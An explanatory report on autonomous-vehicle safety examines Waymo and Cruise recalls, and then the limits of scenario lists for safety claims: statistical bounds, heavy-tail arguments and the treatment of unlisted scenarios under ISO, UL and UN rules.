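Waymo's third recall, for 3,871 vehicles, concerned cars that entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered it during construction.

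Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to the cars not recognising the closures. For the Bay Area events, it says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that gave too much priority to other hazards might, for example, swerve away from a slow lorry into a lane it should have treated as closed.

The 13 events probably represent fewer than 13 separate situations. Twelve of them happened on two days, and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. A confusing set of cones usually leads a human driver to make one error, but in a fleet, every car that passes can repeat the error until someone notices.

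Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. In June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also improved its advance information about planned works and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, where the department of motor vehicles considered the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall for 4,488 vehicles.

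One incident involved a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A rolling roadblock has none of the cones and signs that a system might use to recognise a closure. Someone writing tests for "construction zones" or "lane closures" might not think to include this case.

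According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, reports no collisions or injuries from them, and is still working on a remedy. The fleet had 11 such incidents in 40 days, though the circumstances may be unusual for any one car.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after one of its cars had a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The ADS therefore recognised the officer but did not keep following the instruction once it lost sight of them. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

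### The Cruise crash of October 2023

An earlier crash shows how a failure can arise from a sequence of events. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

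The Cruise car was supposed to pull over after a minor collision, which is reasonable because it clears the lane, but to stay where it was after a serious one. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. The software therefore applied the response for a less serious crash.

Cruise's engineers had prepared for pedestrians, collisions and pulling over, but apparently not for a person lying under the car after another vehicle had thrown her there. Lists of pre-crash scenarios would have helped little, because they end at the impact and the car made its worst mistake afterwards. Asking what could make each planned action dangerous might have helped more, since pulling over after a collision is dangerous if someone is under the car.

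Cruise suspended its driverless service and recalled 950 vehicles, with an update that made them stay in place in such cases. It estimated that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's driving at two million miles a week in October 2025. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet driving that much could have such a crash every 5 to 50 weeks.

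### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the failures by cause. It uses the companies' own explanations where they gave one.

| Failure | Was the hazard on a published list? | Did the ADS recognise it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | Two rules in conflict |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Yes | It stopped, then asked for help | Wrong answer from a person |
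| Flooded road | Yes | Yes | Wrong response |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Yes | No | Not recognised |
| Lane closures in the Bay Area | Yes | In some cases, perhaps | Not recognised, or wrong priority |
| Officer hidden from view | Yes | Yes, at first | Instruction not kept |
| Cruise crash | Its parts, but apparently not the sequence | Recognised a collision, but of the wrong kind | Missing sequence, then wrong response |

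No Waymo failure in the table came from a hazard wholly missing from the published lists, though that judgement depends partly on how broad the entries are. "Construction zone" has been on such lists for years, but few would have an entry for "gap between two cones beside a slow lorry". The Bay Area events are failures to handle a known hazard if the broad entry is enough, but they might count as missing items if the lists are expected to be more detailed. The school bus conflict is less ambiguous, because adding more kinds of bus to the list would not have revealed it.

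The remedies also differ. Waymo could settle the school bus conflict by ranking one rule above the other. For the ramp closures, it needed better recognition and better advance information about roadworks. The remote assistant's mistake may call for changes to the prompt, the training or how much authority an answer carries, none of which would appear in a catalogue of road hazards.

### Failures that do not lead to a recall

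The number of vehicles in a recall counts those with the defective software and does not measure how often they failed. One event led to the flood recall of 3,791 vehicles, while 13 events led to the freeway recall of 3,871. The filings do not give the number of flooded roads or closed lanes that the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They also do not show how many crashes a remedy prevented.

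Recalls also depend on someone noticing the failure. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. The agency judged that earlier incidents were likely, given how far the fleet had driven. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Austin's district reviewed its footage only after the Georgia incident, and none of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. Koopman points out that most known cases come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. Other cities may have no reports because they had no cameras.

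A company's report may also be incomplete. Cruise's first report to NHTSA about the October 2023 crash omitted that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report.

Lists can be useful even though these recalls involved listed hazards. When a list leads engineers to find and correct a problem before release, no recall follows. Failures involving familiar hazards are also easier to notice once cars are in service. For example, the law requires cars to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, and some buses have cameras that record violations. If a car responds badly to a hazard that nobody has named, there may be no record unless it hits someone.

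## Making a safety claim from an incomplete list

The simplest safety argument that uses a list of scenarios has three steps:

1. The list contains every type of scenario that the ADS will meet in its operational design domain (ODD).
2. The ADS handles every type on the list.
3. Therefore, the ADS is safe in its ODD.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but no developer can show that the list is complete. A type on the list may also group together different cases. Tests of "lane closures", for example, may leave out a police rolling roadblock. Both premises can also stop being true, because new kinds of vehicle appear and a software release can create a fault, as one did in Waymo's cars in August 2025.

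The second premise also ignores frequency. No ADS handles every instance of a type, so "handles" means in practice that it rarely fails, and the overall risk depends on how often each type occurs:

R = Σ pᵢ · qᵢ + m · u

Here pᵢ is the share of all scenarios that belong to listed type i, and qᵢ is the ADS's failure rate in that type. The last term covers the unlisted types, where m is their share of all scenarios and u is the failure rate in them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines R over individual scenarios instead of types and calls it the probability of failure per scenario.

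Suppose a developer lists scenario types A and B and correctly measures the ADS's failure rate in each, but underestimates how often type B occurs. Type A makes up one scenario in 100, and the ADS fails in one in a million of those. The developer believes that type B makes up one scenario in a million, and the ADS fails in one in 100 of those. By this estimate, each type adds one failure per 100 million scenarios. But type B actually makes up one scenario in 10,000, so it adds one failure per million scenarios, and the two types together cause about 50 times as many failures as the developer expected.

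Zhao and colleagues point out that R remains unknown even after tests reach 100 percent coverage by some criterion. Coverage does not depend on how often scenarios occur in traffic, and it leaves out unlisted types.

### What a statistical bound means for a fleet

Recorded driving can put a limit on how common an unlisted type could be. With about 46,050 independent samples, a developer has a 99 percent chance of seeing any given type that makes up at least one scenario in 10,000.

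A scenario type that accounts for almost one in 10,000 scenarios can still occur often when a system drives enough miles. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. If, for illustration, each mile contained one scenario, a type just below the limit could occur almost 200 times a week without contradicting the developer's evidence. With five scenarios per mile, it could occur almost 1,000 times a week.

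Most of these encounters might end harmlessly. 200 encounters a week would lead to two failures if the ADS happened to cope with the unlisted type 99 times in 100. But nobody can measure the failure rate for an unidentified type.

The limit also applies to each type separately. In the earlier Good–Turing example, all the unseen types together made up an estimated 0.04 percent of future scenarios, which would be 800 encounters a week for this fleet.

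Under the same assumption, a large fleet would record 46,050 scenarios in about four hours, but it also meets rare types sooner. If a type has not appeared in a given period of driving, the 99 percent limit is always about 4.6 occurrences in another period of the same length. After a year without seeing a type, the operator can say only that it probably occurs less than 4.6 times a year. To lower the limit to once a year, the fleet would have to drive for 4.6 years without seeing the type, and the roads and the software would change during that time. If the company made the fleet ten times as large, the limit for the following year would be ten times as high.

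### The heavy-tail argument

Developers usually respond to an unlisted hazard by adding it to the list and correcting the system. In the NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) explained why this might barely improve safety. He compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

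| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1 percent |
| Distance between surprises after correcting everything seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In both worlds, the developers record about 1,000 surprises and correct every one. In the second world, 99,000 kinds of surprise remain, so the vehicle is only about 1 percent safer. Halving the rate of surprises there would take about 69 billion miles of testing, or more than 600 years for a fleet driving two million miles a week.

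The developers can tell which world they are in from the number of repeats, but not from the total number of surprises. In the first world, nearly every kind of surprise turns up several times, whereas in the second, almost every surprise is of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 99 percent of the next surprises in the second world would also be new.

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide because how closely real traffic resembles the second world is an empirical question. Some evidence comes from related fields. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found a heavy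 tail in the random variation of how people and automated vehicles drive. Their result describes how far behaviour strays from the usual, but not how many different surprises there are.

The argument also assumes that every kind of surprise needs its own correction, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fell into 1,000 groups of 100, and that correcting one member of a group corrected them all. A billion miles of testing would then reveal about 63 percent of the groups, and correcting those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles.

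A correction can also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove an unwanted behavior from such a network.

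In the position paper introduced in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that imagining whole classes of unusual situations will help. But he concludes that vehicles will also need to detect when they are facing a surprise, so that they can stay safe while uncertain.

### Arguing that a list is complete enough

Nobody can prove that a list is complete, so *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) proposes a way to argue that it is sufficiently complete for a stated use, meaning that the scenario categories adequately capture all relevant driving situations. The paper treats completeness as a yes-or-no property and uses percentages only for coverage.

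They write the argument in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram common in safety cases. The analyst puts a claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Glasmacher and colleagues start with "the scenario concept is complete" and divide it according to the six-layer model. The branch for moving objects has three main parts:

- the base scenarios, each of which describes an interaction between the automated vehicle and one other object
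- the combined scenarios, which join several base scenarios
- the abstract properties of traffic from which an ontology derives the base scenarios

For each step, the analyst also writes down a counter-hypothesis, such as "base scenarios are incompletely defined", and looks for evidence for it. An unused branch of the ontology or a stretch of recorded traffic that fits no base scenario would support this counter-hypothesis. If the analyst finds no such evidence in a sufficiently large set of data, they treat the counter-hypothesis as refuted.

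The analyst can also use knowledge of the system. For example, a radar cannot detect colour, so a list for a function that uses only radar can leave out the colours of cars.

Glasmacher and colleagues tried the method on inD, a set of 13,499 paths that road users took through four German urban junctions. Their software found 59,253 base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings. The rules had to define each category by what belongs in it, because a category such as "non-vehicle" would include every unknown object and the search could never reveal a gap.

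This is evidence that the categories suit those four junctions, but Glasmacher and colleagues say the junctions are far from covering any reasonable ODD. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a second of recording that contains a listed interaction may also contain an unlisted one. The number of different base scenarios levelled off as the data grew, but this could be because the recordings come from so few places, as with Celin's 46-kilometre route.

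The trial also left out perception and assumed a generic system that responds only to the movements of other objects. An argument of this kind could therefore succeed for a vehicle that repeatedly misclassifies a woman pushing a bicycle. Glasmacher and colleagues leave detailed work on the other layers to future research and say developers must revisit the argument when new kinds of road user or road layout appear.

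The main benefit of the diagram is that it lets a critic challenge a particular assumption, such as the idea that only movements matter. A regulator who receives just a list of 400 scenario types can only ask whether anything is missing.

### What standards and regulations require

The main standards and regulations all acknowledge that lists have gaps, but they give the job of dealing with them to different people.

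| Document | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of unlisted scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary American standard for safety cases | The developer watches for signs that a claim no longer holds |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | The developer searches for them and argues that those remaining are unlikely |
| ISO 34502 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | The developer derives scenarios systematically, up to what is reasonably foreseeable |
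| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | The manufacturer derives more from the ODD, and for automated parking the authority can demand more |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides how to apply it | The manufacturer covers them in a safety case and monitors vehicles in service |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | As in Regulation 26 |

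*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises the usual terminology of safety standards for emphasising hazards already identified. UL 4600 goes further by requiring feedback from the field and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim in the safety case. For example, a developer who claims that an ADS stops for school buses could set a maximum number of violations per 1,000 encounters. If the fleet exceeds that maximum, the claim is wrong, even if nobody yet knows why.

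Birkemeyer and Schaefer point out that ISO 21448 requires test scenarios to cover the possible scenarios sufficiently, but gives no criterion for "sufficiently". Two companies could therefore follow the standard with lists of very different lengths. ISO 34502 offers a more definite structure for motorways and similar roads, sorting the causes of danger into problems with perception, the behaviour of other traffic, and disturbances to the control of the vehicle.

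The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists traffic scenarios to consider and gives principles for deriving further normal, critical and failure scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD). Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the removal of this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and adds tests for this function.

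One of these tests uses the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place it in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object's size. If it chose an object the size of a standing toddler, a car could pass without being tested on anything as small as a crawling baby. The approval authority can close such gaps by requesting additional scenarios from the ODD, but only if its staff think of those scenarios.

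The UN rules put less weight on a fixed list. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The drafters still had to decide what to list. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some other participants asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the decision, although an annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours.

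The UN has not settled how many scenarios are enough either. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes an explanation of a provision on testing the fallback response. It encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but the revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This gives manufacturers more freedom but makes safety cases harder to compare.

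The June vote did not make either set of UN rules binding on manufacturers everywhere. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. Each participating country starts its own national process for the global regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that cannot adopt the text gives written notice of the reason. GlobalAutoRegs records that a UN working group has reviewed work for a second phase, from 2026 to 2028.

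### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires the system to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is reasonably foreseeable if informed people could have expected the situation to arise in the ODD. It is preventable if a suitable benchmark driver would have avoided it.

The new UN rules use a "competent and careful human driver" as a general benchmark. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply this benchmark, as long as they explain their method, and does not treat any one approach as better by default.

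The earlier cut-in shows how a benchmark separates preventable collisions from the rest. A van moves into the lane of an ADS-driven car that is travelling 20 km/h faster. Suppose the benchmark driver brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay. The car gains 5.6 metres on the van before braking starts and another 2.2 metres before the speeds match, so the driver avoids a collision if the gap is at least 8 metres. With a gap of 6 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable under this benchmark, although an ADS that reacts faster might still avoid it.

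Foreseeability is harder to calculate, and it depends on whose experience counts. An event that happens once in ten million miles could reasonably surprise a single driver, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets it every five weeks on average, so its operator would soon have reason to expect it. Each published incident also makes similar ones more foreseeable for every other company, so leaving an event off the list may become negligent even if it was once excusable.

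Testing only foreseeable and preventable scenarios would teach developers little about how an ADS limits the damage in a crash it cannot avoid. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022) reports that a UN working group wanted its catalogue to include more than the scenarios that people could reasonably foresee and the ADS could avoid. The EU goes further for automated parking and requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that is in its path, cuts in or crosses, which it can do because the cars may not exceed 30 km/h.

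### Longer lists and broader classes

One response to an incomplete list is to keep extending it. DGITM recommends combining traffic hazards with poor visibility and malfunctions to find cases that are extremely rare but severe. A statistical method might ignore the cases with no known probability, but a list can easily include them. Outsiders can also spot omissions in a published list. When the EU regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that its tests concentrated on other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* combines entries in the EU list to find further gaps, and singles out driving at high speed where something blocks the view.

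This work is worth doing because it adds missing entries before a vehicle encounters them on the road. But combining entries only produces scenarios from what is already on the axes, and if the tail is heavy, each addition removes a tiny part of the risk. DGITM says that its list is not fixed and does not demonstrate a quantified level of safety.

A longer list may also fail to capture what a familiar scene means. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole with the same sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any reasonable list would include the person, the pole and the sign, but those entries alone don't distinguish the two scenes.

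Developers can instead define broad classes and test representatives of each. An ADS should avoid a sofa on a motorway whether or not anyone listed sofas, so a test with one large, soft object may cover hundreds of similar ones. This makes testing finite and suits hazards that require the same response from the vehicle.

The weakness is that people choose the classes, while the system may group things differently. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. A test with a pedestrian in a dark coat would have passed, and the tester might then have marked "pedestrian" as covered. Birkemeyer and Schaefer likewise concluded from their cruise-control experiments that classes defined by experts were not sufficient.

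Zhao and colleagues note that there is no formal proof that testing by class finds more faults than testing at random, and that random tests drawn from normal operation can do better in conditions that are not especially unusual. Testing by class can still help estimate the overall risk, but only if testers know how often each class, and each situation within it, occurs.

### Outcome statistics

A company can also measure how often its vehicles crash, without relying on a list. Real traffic contains unlisted types at their true frequencies, so a crash rate includes the last term of R. It also gives the most weight to the faults that cause the most crashes. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers who search for unusual scenarios may fix many 5,000-year bugs and still achieve less than someone who finds a few "5-year bugs" in ordinary driving. Waymo's record over hundreds of millions of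 miles is the best example of such evidence, and probably no list could have supported as strong a conclusion about injury crashes overall.

But developers get the evidence only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Koopman estimated in 2018 that a developer who wants to show no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles would need about a billion miles of testing, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. If the software changes during testing, the developer has to argue that the earlier miles still count as evidence.

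Automated vehicles with a good average safety record can also have serious faults. Koopman and Widen want these vehicles to meet criteria beyond lower overall risk, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving in a way that would count as negligence in a person. A company's vehicles could fail both criteria while preventing more injuries than they cause. Whether society should accept that trade-off is partly an ethical question, but a school district can ask a company to stop its vehicles from passing school buses without answering it.

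### General learned models

People learn to drive without a list of every scenario, and they usually cope with a sofa on the road the first time they see one. Some developers hope that a large network trained on enough varied data will do the same. This would be the most direct way to deal with the heavy tail, because a model that had learned to avoid obstacles in general would not need a separate correction for each. In the calculation with 1,000 groups, this general learning would turn many small problems into a few large ones.

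Mobileye, which sells driving systems and so has an interest in the debate, argues that such learning slows down in the tail. In Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, the company gives two reasons. Each rare case appears only a handful of times in the data, and the recordings show only one of several safe things the driver could have done. Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail* expresses the effect as a formula. If the i-th most common case has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1, the exponent that describes the rate of improvement is

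α = (β − 1) / 2β

For β = 1.25, α is 0.1. If errors are proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, halving them takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. The result depends strongly on β. For β = 2, α is 0.25, and halving the errors takes 16 times as much data. The result also assumes a particular way of learning, which a developer could improve.

Anyone who bases a safety claim on a general model still has to show that the model generalises. Adejumo and colleagues' vision-language monitor did worse on new families of scenarios after training on listed ones. Success on one set of unseen cases is encouraging, but the next set may differ in a way nobody anticipated.

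Koopman argues that companies already concede the point by employing remote assistants. A car that detects an unfamiliar situation can request help from a person, who may be able to interpret it without any list. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases. The assistant then has to understand the situation in time and have enough control over the car to resolve it. Even then the assistant may be wrong, as happened with the school bus in January 2026. A power cut could also leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, with too few assistants to answer them.

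### A claim that includes its limits

None of these approaches reduces the risk from unlisted scenarios to zero or measures it before deployment. An operator can still make a useful claim by stating what it has tested, what the evidence rules out, and when the claim expires. It might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Version 12 of the software may carry passengers in the mapped area, on roads with speed limits up to 64 km/h and in rain up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over ten minutes. It met the published pass criteria for all 400 scenario types on list 9. The operator does not claim that this list is complete. From March to August 2026 it sampled 461,000 scenarios in these conditions, each from a different drive, and found no type missing from the list. Any single unlisted type that made up at least one in 100,000 scenarios during that period would have had at least a 99 percent chance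 of appearing in the sample. At two million miles a week and an assumed one scenario per mile, a slightly rarer type could occur almost 20 times a week. There may be several such types, and the operator does not know whether the software handles them safely. The operator will review a random sample of drives every week, including drives in which the software reported nothing unusual. It will publish each new type and restrict the service wherever one has led to a dangerous failure. If the software, the mapped area or the permitted conditions change, this claim lapses and the operator must justify it again.

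The promise to review drives means little unless it states what share of the drives will be reviewed. If people review 1 percent, a type that occurs 20 times a week will turn up in their sample about once every five weeks. To have a 99 percent chance of seeing it within a week, they would have to review about 23 percent.
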